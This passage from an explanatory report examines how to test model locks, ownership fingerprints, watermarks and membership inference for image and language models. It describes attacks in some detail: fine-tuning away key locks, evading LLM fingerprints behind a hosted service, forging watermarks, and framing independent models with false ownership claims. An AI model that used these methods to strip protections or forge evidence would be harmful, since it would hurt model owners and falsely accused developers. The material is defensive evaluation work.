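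Most importantly, the gap does not measure how hard the model is to repair. GoodDiffusion's gap was about 350 points for enlarging faces, but 200 steps of fine-tuning removed all of it.

### Guessing, recovering and sharing the key

A thief may try to guess the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 10²² years. This protects the model only if a nearly correct key works no better than a random one. If the pictures improve gradually as more bits are right, the key is easier to find than its length suggests. The tester should plot picture quality for keys with 1, 8, 32 and 64 wrong bits, and the curve should be flat. Gai and colleagues call the time needed to crack PCDiff exponential, but their own formula is polynomial, so the time grows much more slowly than they claim.

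ModelLock is an example of a gradual lock. Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the public editing model and its settings but not the prompt. On pet pictures, easily guessed wrong prompts gave an average accuracy of 62.8%, about 30 points below the accuracy with the right prompt. If ten edited pictures leaked and the attacker asked GPT-4V to suggest a prompt from them, the average was 68.5%. When the owner had customised the editing model with a small add-on that the attacker didn't have, these averages fell to 6.5% and 37.2%. Most of the security came from the secret add-on, so the studio should also test what happens if that leaks.

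An attacker can also try to work out the key from the stolen weights. *GoodDiffusion* tested this on its own design and on a simpler version with one fixed signature for every picture, similar to FMLock's single noise pattern. Besides the weights, the attacker had 10,000 pairs of training pictures.

| Task | FID with the real fixed signature | FID with the recovered one | Usable pictures, fixed signature | Usable pictures, signature for each picture |
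|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging | 25.6 | 57.0 | 98.5% | 0% |
| Filling in missing parts | 23.5 | 86.2 | 69.2% | 0% |
| Sharpening | 24.8 | 66.0 | 100% | 0.04% |

The recovered signature produced clearly worse pictures than the real one, but it got past the lock most of the time. A tester who counted only exact matches with the secret could have reported that the attacker never found the key. Shi and colleagues define the key recovery rate by whether attackers can "reconstruct or infer the secret credential", and a tester should count any substitute that works.

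When each picture had its own signature, no single recovered signature worked. *GoodDiffusion* also reports training a substitute for the owner's signature network, and after 200 steps the model still returned only warning images. This is weak evidence that the lock holds, because 200 steps is a short training run and the paper reports only one setting.

A customer can also give the key away, which the survey's robustness measures for locks don't cover. The tester can check how many copies one leaked key opens and whether the owner can tell who leaked it. In the studio's case, one leaked key opens every copy and the owner can't tell who leaked it, because everyone downloads the same file and uses the same key.

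*Staining and Locking Computer Vision Models Without Retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to lock a model by changing its weights directly, so an owner can give every customer a separate lock without training the model again. A leaked key would then open only one customer's copy, but that customer could still pass on the key and the file together. Sutton and colleagues tested the method on models that classify pictures or find objects in them, and suggest that it could extend to generative models such as GANs, an older kind of image generator.

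With GoodDiffusion, a leaked signature is useless for any other picture. But customers have to request a signature from the owner for every input, so the owner must keep a service running, and anyone who breaks into that service gets the lock's whole secret. The early test on Stable Diffusion lacked this protection against leaks because its key was one text that works in every prompt.

Locks for language models are mostly designed for leaks of this kind. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) proposes a lock for chatbot companies that want to sell single features, such as maths or coding, and its requirements include resistance to shared credentials. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a model to respond only to queries that begin with certain wake words, in case someone leaks the company's API key. Wake words that customers can remember are easier to guess than 128 random bits. In both cases the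 company runs the model on its own servers, so these locks defend against a weaker thief than the one the studio faces.

### Training the lock away

Even if the key is safe, a thief can fine-tune the model until it works without one. *GoodDiffusion* tested this attack on its model for enlarging pictures of faces, using 256 pairs of pictures in each training step. For comparison, it gave an untrained network the same training. On the SSIM scale of image similarity, 1 is a perfect match with the correct picture.

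| Training steps | Locked model, FID | Fresh network, FID | Locked model, SSIM | Fresh network, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375.5 | 97.8 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 75.2 | 22.4 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 45.2 | 24.6 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 25.1 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 22.5 | 25.2 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

By step 50, every unsigned picture got past the lock. By step 200, after 51,200 pairs, the thief's model had a better FID than the paying customers' (22.5 against 28.3) and the same SSIM. Fine-tuning had removed the lock and, measured by FID, the loss of quality that came with it. SSIM was still below the unprotected model's 0.90.

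The paper nevertheless concludes that a thief has no reason to steal the model, because a network trained from scratch always performs better. The SSIM figures support this at every step, but the FID at step 200 doesn't. The argument also relies on the task being easy. The fresh network almost matched the finished, unprotected model (22.4 against 22.1) after 50 steps, probably because a small photograph of a face already contains most of what the enlarged one needs. A text prompt contains much less of the image it describes. If a few hundred steps of fine-tuning could break a text-to-image model's lock, the thief would save nearly all the cost of training from scratch, about $600,000 for Stable Diffusion.

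### A repair curve

The comparison in that table is more informative than any single score, and the studio could publish one for its own lock. A repair curve shows the quality that a thief regains against the data and computing spent, next to what the same money would buy elsewhere. The thief's cheapest alternative is usually to fine-tune the free model, so it belongs on the chart along with training from scratch. In this invented example, the studio's model has an FID of 15 with the key:

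| Images used | Cost of computing | Locked copy after fine-tuning | Free model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 120 | 30 |
| 100 | $5 | 60 | 29 |
| 1,000 | $50 | 20 | 27 |
| 10,000 | $500 | 15 | 20 |
| 40,000 | $2,000 | 15 | 15 |

The FID gap starts at 105 points and falls to 5 after fine-tuning on 1,000 images, so the thief closes 95% of it for $50. The copy becomes better than the free model somewhere between $5 and $50, so a tester who stopped at 100 images would have reported that the lock held.

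The studio can summarise the curve as a ratio for any quality $q$:

$$R(q) = \frac{\text{cost of repairing the locked copy to quality } q}{\text{cost of reaching } q \text{ by the cheapest other route}}$$

If $R$ is 1 or more, repairing the stolen model saves the thief no money. Reaching an FID of 20 costs $50 with the repaired model and $500 with the free model, so $R$ is 0.1. For an FID of 15, the costs are $500 and $2,000, so $R$ is 0.25. The lock fails at both levels, although the thief still has to pay for the repair.

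The cost of repairing a stolen model should be compared with the cost of training from scratch only if no decent free model exists. Suppose a better lock raised the cost of repair to $5,000. That is far less than the $600,000 needed to train a new model, but a sensible thief would spend $2,000 on the free model instead, so the lock would have worked.

The curve depends on the attacker's skill and data. A poorly chosen learning rate can make a lock look strong, so the tester should try several settings and report the attacker's best result at each budget. The tester should also measure the curve once with public pictures and once with pictures similar to the owner's. Gao and colleagues state that a thief cannot easily fine-tune a model locked with ModelLock without the private training data, but the experiments in the main paper do not test this. A thief in the same business may also have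 similar data.

Some researchers try to flatten the curve. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues change the weight matrices so that further training becomes slow and unstable. Training has to take tiny steps when the slope of the model's error is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. They prove that the weight matrices alone can control this unevenness, and describe their experiments as early. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) trains a language model around a secret subset of its weights and then releases all of them. Fine-tuning without knowing the subset works against what the model learned, and the gains were consistently smaller across many tasks.

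Neither method stops anyone from using the model as released, so the studio would still need a lock. The second method also has to be in place before the main training begins. The attacker in such a test should know how the developer changed the weights. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, these methods can at most raise $R$.

### How little the published tests cover

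Few locks exist for image generators, and only some of their designers have tested them against an attacker who adapts. Shi and colleagues find that protections for models are mostly reactive and call robustness to adaptive attacks one of the weakest parts of the research.

PCDiff has the largest gap in its evidence because Gai and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could make the model work without the key. They tried wrong keys, removed parts of the lock and ran the distorted pictures through image restoration. Of these attacks, only removing parts requires knowledge of the lock, because the attacker must know where the parts are. Gai and colleagues also designed PCDiff to work alongside a watermark, which a studio would want in case the lock fails.

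Gao and colleagues tested ModelLock against an attacker who knew its design but could only guess at prompts. *GoodDiffusion* reports the widest set of attacks, including the one that broke its lock, but its tests on Stable Diffusion include no attacks.

Language models have more locks, but the evidence on whether a thief can repair a locked model is no better. *Secure Your Model* (Tang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attempts to bypass its secret prompt damage the model's performance. That result could hold at a small attack budget but not at a larger one, as happened with GoodDiffusion's FIDs at 50 and 200 steps. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025) scrambles a model's internal signals and allows several keys, which would limit the damage from one leaked key.

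None of these papers gives a repair curve for a text-to-image model, so the studio would have to measure its own. Testing both the locked copy and the free model at the three budgets of $50, $500 and $2,000 would cost about $5,000 in computing, not counting repeats with other settings.

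## Testing a proof that a model is yours

The studio's fourth claim is that it can prove a copy of its model is its own. It needs that proof most if the lock fails. A thief who repaired a stolen copy for $50 can offer it on a website under another name, and the studio must then convince a court or a hosting company that the website runs its model. The evidence is weak if it could just as easily implicate an innocent developer.

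An ownership test is therefore a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the studio has to reject, is that the suspect model is independent, meaning that its developer built it without the studio's weights. A model that learned from the same public pictures is still independent, and whether it used one painter's work is a separate question with its own tests. An ownership test can miss a copy or flag an independent model, and either error can happen by accident or by design:

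| Error | By accident | By design |
|---|---|---|
| The test misses a copy | Fine-tuning or compression has worn the signal away | The thief hides the signal |
| The test flags an independent model | The model matches by chance | The accuser prepares false evidence |

The studio has already named a false accusation as the costlier error, so it fixes the false positive rate first.

### Bits, p-values and averages

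Many image watermarks hide a string of bits, and papers often report bit accuracy, the average share of bits that the detector reads correctly. This average doesn't show how many pictures the owner could identify. Suppose two 48-bit watermarks both have a bit accuracy of about 85%. With watermark A, the detector reads 41 bits correctly in every picture. With watermark B, it reads all 48 bits correctly in 70% of pictures and half of them, no better than chance, in the other 30%. If the owner requires at least 41 matching bits, A identifies every picture and B identifies 70%. If the owner requires at least 44, A identifies none and B still identifies 70%.

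The p-value measures the strength of a match as the probability that an independent model, or an unmarked picture, would match at least as well as the suspect did. For example, Stable Signature's p-value for 41 matching bits out of 48 is three in ten million. The studio chooses the largest p-value it will accept, which sets the false positive rate, and then reports the share of real copies that pass.

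*CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested forgeries of a watermark called Gaussian Shading. Bit accuracy was 100% on genuine pictures and 88.8% on forged ones, but every forgery still passed the detector's threshold.

Overall accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is also a poor measure of a test. A test that is right about 98% of copies and 98% of independent models is 98% accurate, but using it on 10,000 innocent developers would lead to about 200 false accusations.

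### The threshold in PROSE

In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked out a complete threshold for PROSE, a fingerprint for language models. PROSE marks a model through the way it phrases its conclusions. The owner picks a subject, such as school maths problems, and writes four private templates, each describing how the parts of a closing sentence relate to one another. "The result comes to 42 after the values are added" fits one of them, and so does any rewording with the same structure.

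Another AI model then writes 500 maths answers that end in one of these ways. The owner mixes them with 500 ordinary answers on general subjects and fine-tunes the model on all 1,000. To test a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 new maths questions and counts the answers whose last sentence fits a template. Three fingerprinted models gave 98, 100 and 96 matches. On 500 questions from five other test sets, one of these models gave none.

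The threshold depends on how often an independent model would match by coincidence. Sun and colleagues put 100 maths questions to each of three models without the fingerprint and found no matches. By the formula from the copying test, each model's true rate could still be as high as 2.95%. Pooling the results into 300 tries would have lowered this bound to about 1%, but they kept the models separate because models may differ in how often they match.

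At a rate of 2.95%, an independent model would give about three matches in 100 answers. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a count of independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to rise above its average. For $M$ questions, a match rate of at most $p_0$ and a false positive rate of $\alpha$, it gives the threshold

$$\tau = \left\lceil M p_0 + \sqrt{\frac{M}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}}\,\right\rceil$$

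With 100 questions and a false positive rate of one in a thousand, the threshold is 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.54, which rounds up to 22 matches. The paper gives the rule once as at least 22 matches and once as more than 22, so an owner should choose one before testing anyone.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious bound because it doesn't account for how rare matches are. The exact binomial probability is 0.08% for ten or more matches and 0.29% for nine or more, so ten matches would be enough to meet the limit of one in a thousand. The exact probability of 22 or more is below one in a trillion.

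Both calculations assume that the answers are independent and that no independent model matches more than 2.95% of the time. The second assumption is harder to defend because it rests on three control models, two of which are different sizes of Qwen2.5. Suppose one independent model in 200 happens to end half its maths answers in a way that fits a template. It would score about 50 and be wrongly flagged. Three controls picked at random would include no such model 98.5% of the time, but the real false positive rate would be at least 0.5%, five times the stated limit.

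Testing more control models would reveal this problem, but asking more questions would not. If the test flags none of three independent models, it could still flag as many as 63% of all such models. If it flags none of the 1,000 control models the studio planned to test, that share is below 0.3%. The studio would need to test about 3,000 to show directly that the share is below one in a thousand.

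### Testing 10,000 suspects

Suppose the studio tests 10,000 hosted models with a test whose false positive rate really is one in a thousand. If none of the models is a copy, the studio should expect to flag about ten by mistake and is almost certain to flag at least one. If five are copies and the test catches all five, the studio will flag about 15 models, and about two-thirds of those will not be copies even though each has a p-value of at most 0.001. An accused developer should therefore ask how many other models the studio tested.

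The usual remedy is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false accusation below 1%, each of the 10,000 tests needs a false positive rate of one in a million. For PROSE, that raises the threshold to 30 matches with Hoeffding's inequality or 15 with the exact count. Intact fingerprinted models score above 90, so they still pass easily.

The studio could also ask the flagged models 100 new questions. This would clear models that matched by chance, but a model that regularly ends its answers that way would match again. Testing the models on a different subject would help more. Sun and colleagues also built a version of PROSE for medical questions, and fingerprinted models scored 94 to 96 on it. There is no particular reason to expect a model that happens to phrase its maths answers like the owner's to do the same with its diagnoses.

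### What survives ordinary changes

A copy rarely stays as its owner released it. People fine-tune it, prune it, or quantise it, which means storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Sun and colleagues compared PROSE with five other fingerprints after such changes:

- Chain & Hash teaches the model fixed answers to ten secret questions, and two matches count as proof.
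- Instructional Fingerprinting uses eight secret questions, and one match is enough.
- Scalable Fingerprinting uses 1,024 secret questions, with answers that the model would otherwise be unlikely to give.
- CTCC hides the signal in how answers relate across the turns of a conversation.
- SCW slightly shifts the choice of words in maths answers.

The table gives the verdicts for the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested.

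| Change to the copy | Chain & Hash | Instructional | Scalable | CTCC | SCW | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantisation | Found | Missed | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Pruning half the weights | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca (general instructions) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Fine-tuning on Dolly (general instructions) | Missed | Found | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
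| Fine-tuning on maths problems | Found | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Distillation, 5% maths questions | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Found |

Each fingerprint has its own decision rule, so the columns do not share a false positive rate. A scheme that accepts one match in eight will find more copies than a stricter one. The verdicts also don't show how close each result was to the threshold. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Instructional Fingerprinting still counted as found because one of its eight questions worked.

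In the distillation test, the attacker trained a new model on 1,000 answers from the fingerprinted one. When 50 of those answers were about maths, the new model gave 57 matches out of 100. With more maths questions, the count rose to around 90.

This persistence also means that an honest developer could end up with a model that exceeds the threshold after training on a public dataset where someone has posted a few dozen of the owner's model's maths answers. If a fingerprint survives distillation, a match shows that the suspect learned from the owner's model, directly or indirectly, but not that anyone took the weights. The owner should claim only what the match shows, and the control models should include some trained on public collections of AI-written text.

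*Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fingerprint image generators like the studio's without changing their weights. For a few prompts, often linked to memorised training pictures, a generator produces nearly the same picture whatever random noise it starts from. The owner finds four such prompts, requests four pictures for each from the suspect model, and averages the SSCD similarity scores between pictures made from the same prompt. This takes only 16 queries. Huang and colleagues report that the fingerprint survives fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation.

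Their p-value compares the suspect's score with the scores of the owner's own model on ordinary prompts. A low value shows that the suspect's pictures are unusually alike. It doesn't give the chance that an independent model would behave the same way on those four prompts, which could happen if both models had memorised the same widely copied picture. To address this, Huang and colleagues trained four small models on the same data with different random seeds, and each fingerprint matched its own model far better than the other three. This gives 12 mismatched pairs, so even if none of them produced a false match, the true false-match rate could be as high as 22%.

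### Thieves who hide the fingerprint

People usually fine-tune or prune a model for reasons other than removing a fingerprint. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprints against a thief who runs the stolen model behind a website and tries to avoid detection. This thief has the weights and knows how the fingerprint works, but doesn't know the owner's secret questions. The researchers also assumed that the thief has no other model of the same quality.

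They counted the share of secret questions that no longer produced a valid match. It was 100% for eight of the ten schemes and 94% for EditMF. A watermark that appears only in answers on one subject did best, with 65%. The stolen models lost little accuracy on four standard benchmarks. The eight schemes that failed completely include Chain & Hash, which had survived quantisation and pruning in the tests by Sun and colleagues, and the method behind Scalable Fingerprinting, which Nasery had helped design.

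Nasery and colleagues trace the failures to four weaknesses. Some owners accept only an exact answer, some models give the secret answer with unusually high probability, some secret questions don't resemble anything a customer would type, and some statistical signals also appear in ordinary answers. An owner can counter evasion by accepting a looser match, such as one keyword anywhere in the answer. But independent models will then match more often too, so the owner has to recalculate the threshold.

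An ownership test can succeed even when most of its questions fail. If 65 out of 100 questions fail, the 35 that still match would be enough under PROSE's threshold of 22. If 94 fail, the remaining six would fall short of that threshold, but they could be conclusive for a scheme whose secret answers no independent model would ever give. Testers should therefore also report the share of stolen models that the owner can still identify at a fixed false positive rate.

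*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a fingerprint meant to work even when a thief controls everything the model returns. A registration authority uses a secret key to build an encoder that scrambles text, and the owner trains the model to unscramble it. In a dispute, a judge sends the suspect model a scrambled sentence and checks how similar the reply is to the original. The encoder stays outside the weights, so the thief can't study it, and an error-correcting code can repair altered replies. Xiong and colleagues report that iSeal identified all 12 language models tested under more than ten attacks, while the success rate of older fingerprints fell to 0% under some of the attacks.

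The iSeal paper argues that its method prevents false claims partly because two owners would almost never draw the same key, with a probability of $16^{-32}$. That probability differs from the test's false positive rate, which is the chance that an independent model's reply resembles the hidden sentence closely enough to pass. The false positive rate depends on the similarity cut-off, and a tester has to measure it on control models. A tester should also test against a thief who refuses odd-looking requests, because scrambled sentences could have the same weakness that Nasery and colleagues found in some older schemes.

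PROSE avoids both exact answers and odd questions. Its fingerprint survived when another AI model translated every reply into French and back. But Sun and colleagues assumed that the thief doesn't know the templates. They leave to future research the cases where a thief discovers the templates or designs an attack specifically against PROSE.

### The dishonest accuser

An owner can also cheat by claiming that an independently built model was copied from theirs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, pointed out that most designers of ownership tests had considered only dishonest suspects. They surveyed 16 schemes, mostly for models that classify pictures, and tried to make false claims against independent models under five of them. The claims succeeded against every model they tried, including the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service.

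The accuser needed data similar to the suspect's training data, but no access to the suspect's model. The false evidence was a set of test pictures that independently trained models also get wrong in the way the accuser predicted. A judge who runs the test would mistake these ordinary shared errors for a fingerprint.

Depositing dated copies of the secret questions with a trusted party before release does not prevent this, because a dishonest accuser can prepare evidence that fits most models, deposit it, and wait for a competitor to release one. The date does settle who came first when two people claim the same model, and Huang and colleagues use it for that.

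The judge's threshold affects how easily a false claim succeeds. Liu and colleagues describe three ways to set it: the highest score of any independent model, the lowest score of any known copy, or an average over both groups. For PROSE, the three controls scored 0 and a distilled copy scored 57, so the first threshold would let a single match prove ownership. The second would require more than 57 matches, and a thief could escape by weakening the fingerprint slightly. Liu and colleagues consider the average the most sensible choice in practice, and the lowest copy's score the hardest on a dishonest accuser.

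A judge also needs control models that the accuser has never seen. If a dishonest owner wrote a PROSE template for a sentence that many models use anyway, an independent model might match it 40 times out of 100. The owner could publish results for three controls that happen not to use the sentence. A judge who ran the same 100 questions on 50 models they chose themselves would find models that do use it. In iSeal, the registration authority chooses the hidden sentences, so the accuser has no control over the questions.

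### Forged watermarks

The studio could also put a watermark in its pictures and use the mark as evidence that a website runs its model. An attacker can try to remove the mark from a picture the model made, or forge it on one the model didn't make. The attacker could use a forged mark to frame an innocent website, blame the studio for an offensive picture, or make a real photograph look AI-generated. An attacker can forge many recent watermarks with only one marked picture and their own diffusion model, without the owner's key.

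*Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-Based Semantic Deflection* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests several watermarks, including the paper's own method, PAI, against both kinds of attack. The last column below averages the two results for each watermark.

| Watermark | Owner still identified after removal attempts | Forgeries rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
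| Stable Signature | 44% | 99.9% | 72% |
| Tree-Ring | 53% | 89% | 71% |
| Gaussian Shading | 99.9% | 16% | 58% |
| PAI | 99% | 96% | 98% |

Stable Signature is vulnerable to removal but not forgery, and Gaussian Shading is the reverse. A studio that cares only about stripped marks would therefore be better protected by Gaussian Shading, although Stable Signature has the better average across the two attacks. If a detector relies on a single score, lowering its threshold catches more stripped pictures but also accepts more forgeries, because removal lowers the score and forgery raises it. PAI also uses the direction in which an attack moved the picture's underlying noise, which differs between removal and forgery.

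Even the removal column averages over different attacks. Stable Signature's owner could still identify 88% of pictures after one attack but only 0.3% after another. A thief will use the attack that works, so testers should report the worst result for each kind of attack. Results also differ between papers. In the table's source, Tree-Ring rejected 79% of forgeries made by generating a new picture from a marked one, while Lai and colleagues found that it accepted 91% of forgeries of that type. Different models and thresholds may explain the gap.

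Lai and colleagues designed CSGuard to reject such forgeries. It uses a secret matrix both to mark a picture and to check it. It accepted 28% of forgeries, compared with 91% to 100% for six earlier watermarks, and still recognised every genuine picture. The published rates are multiples of 1/32, which would fit a test on 32 pictures. In that case, CSGuard accepted nine forgeries, and the true rate could be from 14% to 47%.

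A forgery score means little by itself. In one experiment, replacing a component of CSGuard with random numbers made almost every forgery fail, but the detector also recognised only 6% of genuine pictures because the watermark had stopped working. CSGuard is also vulnerable when the attacker has the same model as the owner, as everyone who downloads the studio's model would.

*Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests that situation. Its method, Tripwire-WM, hides a coded description of the picture's content along with the watermark. A forged picture carries the original's description, which doesn't match the forged picture's content, so the detector reports a forgery instead of just finding no valid mark. The table gives results for one underlying watermark and an attacker who has the owner's model. SemBind is an earlier defence, and G-Cos is a separate detector that looks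 for unusual noise.

| Defence | Genuine pictures accepted | Genuine pictures accepted after blurring | Forged new pictures accepted | Real photographs with a forged mark accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.4% | 96.9% | 100% |
| SemBind | 99.9% | 95.6% | 46.2% | 55% |
| G-Cos | 99.7% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 98% |
| Tripwire-WM | 99.0% | 97.4% | 1.8% | 0% |

G-Cos reported 98% of the blurred genuine pictures as forgeries. Without the column for blurred pictures, it would look like a weak but harmless defence. Tripwire-WM raised false alarms on at most 1% of genuine pictures, without a measurable change in FID, but a service that checks a million genuine pictures could still make 10,000 false reports of forgery.

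The zero in the last column comes from 100 pictures, so the true rate could be 3%. On a second set of prompts, less similar to those used to make the method's training pictures, Tripwire-WM accepted 11% to 13% of forged new pictures. Wang and colleagues assume that attackers can't query the detector, so their results do not cover a detector that anyone can use.

PAI, CSGuard and Tripwire-WM all place the mark while a picture is being generated, starting with the random noise. A thief with the studio's weights can skip that step, so none of the three can support the studio's fourth claim, which needs a signal that comes with the weights. Stable Signature provides one, but it has the worst removal score in the table of attacks. The other candidate is a natural fingerprint like the one Huang and colleagues propose, which the studio would have to test on far more than four independent models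 before accusing anyone.

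## Testing a proof that your data trained a model

The studio's fifth claim is that a second painter can show that the studio trained its model on her 300 pictures. This is harder than proving ownership was for the studio. The studio built the model, so it could add a signal to detect later, and it could also run its test on other developers' models. The painter has to show that the model would behave differently if it had not been trained on her pictures, and nobody has a version trained without them.

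*Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong et al., 2026) uses training data to prove that a developer owns a diffusion model. The owner keeps part of the training set secret and checks whether the suspect model responds to that part as a model trained on it would. For comparison, the owner runs the same check on public models that never trained on the secret pictures. The painter can't rely on public models for comparison, because her pictures are public and other developers may have scraped them. The control that the studio wrote down for this claim, models trained without her pictures, is therefore the hardest of the seven fields to fill.

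### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether an item was in a model's training set. For a diffusion model, the tester adds noise to a picture and measures the model's error in predicting that noise. Training lowers this error for the pictures used, so an unusually low error suggests that the model trained on that picture. The tester uses a moderate amount of noise because predicting it is easy for any picture when there is very little and hard for any picture when there is a lot.

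The weakness of this test is that some pictures are easier to denoise than others. A model may denoise an unseen picture of a clear sky more accurately than a picture of a crowded street it trained on. Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, measured denoising errors in a small model trained on CIFAR-10. Even at the noise level that best separated training pictures from unseen ones, the errors for the two groups overlapped by 45%.

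### Why nobody can measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that no such test, present or future, can support an accusation against a large commercial model. They begin by stating exactly what a false positive would be. Imagine that the developer has collected a dataset that includes the painter's picture $x$ and then tosses a coin. On heads, the developer trains on everything. On tails, the developer removes $x$ and trains on the rest, $D_0$. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed tails, and the false positive rate is

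$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right]$$

Here $f$ is a model trained on $D_0$, $T$ is the measurement, such as the error on $x$, and $S$ is the range of values that the test treats as proof. The probability is over repeated training runs, so measuring it requires training the model many times without $x$. By the rule of three from the copying test, the painter would need about 300 such models with no false alarms to show that the false alarm rate is below 1%. At $600,000 each, they would cost $180 million. She would also need the studio's full dataset, and if she had that, she could look for her pictures in it.

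Researchers have tried three substitutes for the missing models, and Zhang and colleagues reject all of them. The most common is to run the test on material that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended, and count the false positives. This measures how one model responds to many articles, but the accuser needs to know how often models trained without a particular article would respond to it in the same way. Suppose that half of all models trained without a certain picture had an error of 0 on it and the other half had an error of 1, while every other unseen picture always gave an error of 1. A test that flags errors below 0.5 would be wrong about this picture for half of those models, but a trial on the other pictures would find no false positives. Newer articles also mention later events, so the test may be detecting an article's age instead of whether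 the model was trained on it.

The second substitute reduces that difference by taking items from just before and just after the end of training. Researchers did this for the language model OpenLLaMA with scientific papers from the months on either side of February 2023. The method works only for material from a narrow window, and the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case none of the chosen papers were in the training set. A model is also more likely to memorize works that have been online long enough to be widely copied.

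The third is to compare the published work with versions that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, so the book could equally have been about "Leo Osborne". Even if a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from the training data, the model will still assign a higher probability to the real text than to the Osborne version, because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would also have to undo the changes that publishing the work made to the rest of the internet.

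This matters for the painter too. If she compares her published pictures with unpublished ones from her storeroom, the model may fit the published ones better because other artists imitated them or bloggers photographed the posters. A positive result would then show that the model was trained on her work or on something her work influenced, but not that the studio took files from her website.

### How a mismatch inflates the scores

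The second problem with the first substitute, that used and unused items differ in other ways, had already affected published results on image models. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) found two defects in earlier evaluations. Some used small models that had trained on the same pictures hundreds of times, while large models train on most pictures about once. Others took the training pictures from one collection and the unseen pictures from another.

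Their benchmark, CopyMark, repeats the tests with these defects corrected. The table shows three attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two cases, and only the source of the unseen pictures changes between them. In the first case they come from MS-COCO, a separate collection of everyday photographs, and in the second from LAION, like the training pictures.

| Attack | MS-COCO: training pictures caught at a 1% false positive rate | MS-COCO: AUC | LAION: training pictures caught at a 1% false positive rate | LAION: AUC |
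|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 28.9% | 0.70 | 1.3% | 0.52 |
| PIA | 31.2% | 0.76 | 1.3% | 0.54 |
| PFAMI | 21.2% | 0.59 | 1.6% | 0.51 |

With matched pictures, the attacks flag training pictures barely more often than unseen ones. A fourth attack, GSA, trains a classifier on signals from inside the model. It looked perfect on the pictures used to train the classifier. On fresh pictures from LAION, one version caught 70% of the training pictures but wrongly flagged 27% of the others, although Liang and You had set its threshold to wrongly flag 1%.

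They also trained an ordinary image classifier to separate the two groups without any access to Stable Diffusion. When the unseen pictures came from MS-COCO, the classifier caught 90% of the training pictures and wrongly flagged 12% of the others, performing about as well as GSA. A tester should always run such a blind classifier, because any success it has must come from differences between the collections.

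CopyMark gives less precise evidence about over-training. PFAMI identified 50% of the training pictures for a face generator that had seen each one 500 times, and 1% for a comic generator that had seen each one once. But the unseen faces came from a different collection than the training faces, and the two models differ in other ways, so over-training may explain only part of the difference.

Attacks have improved since. For fine-tuned models, Joseph and Hoshen subtract the original model's error on a picture from the fine-tuned model's error, which corrects for some pictures being easier than others. On three fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, this identified 97% to nearly 100% of the training pictures at a 1% false positive rate. A painter whose work was used in such a fine-tuning could run this test if the original model is public. No earlier model exists for pictures in the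 original training run, so for those they compare one model's errors at neighbouring noise levels. This identified 62% of the training pictures on CIFAR-10, but only 12% and 10% on two other small datasets.

### Pooling a whole collection

Dataset inference tests a whole collection at once, because a signal that is weak in one picture can become strong across hundreds. In *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024), the owner gives an arbitrator the published pictures and an equal number of unpublished ones of the same kind. The arbitrator measures the suspect model's response to each picture in several ways, including the older membership attacks, and trains a simple scoring model on part of both sets. The arbitrator then uses a t-test to compare the two sets' average scores on the remaining pictures, and concludes that the model was trained on the published set if the p-value is below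 0.01.

Dubiński and colleagues tested eight image generators. The table gives five of them. The third column is calculated from their training settings.

| Model | Training pictures | Times the model saw each one | Published pictures needed | Detected with 1,000 published pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-ViT256-T2I-Deep | 83,000 | About 3,100 | 70 | 100% |
| U-ViT256-T2I | 83,000 | About 3,100 | 200 | 100% |
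| DiT512 | 1.2 million | About 85 | 1,000 | 94% |
| U-ViT256 | 1.2 million | About 430 | 3,000 | 63% |
| LDM256 | 1.2 million | About 180 | 6,000 | 25% |

The painter's 300 pictures would be enough for the first two models if she also had 300 unpublished ones. Adding signals from a newer attack reduced the number needed to 30 for the first model and 4,000 for the last. But the small figures come from models trained on each picture thousands of times. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on about 600 million pictures once each, so an individual artist would probably need far more pictures than these figures suggest.

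The method also needs the model's noise predictions at chosen steps, which the painter can get only because the studio publishes its weights.

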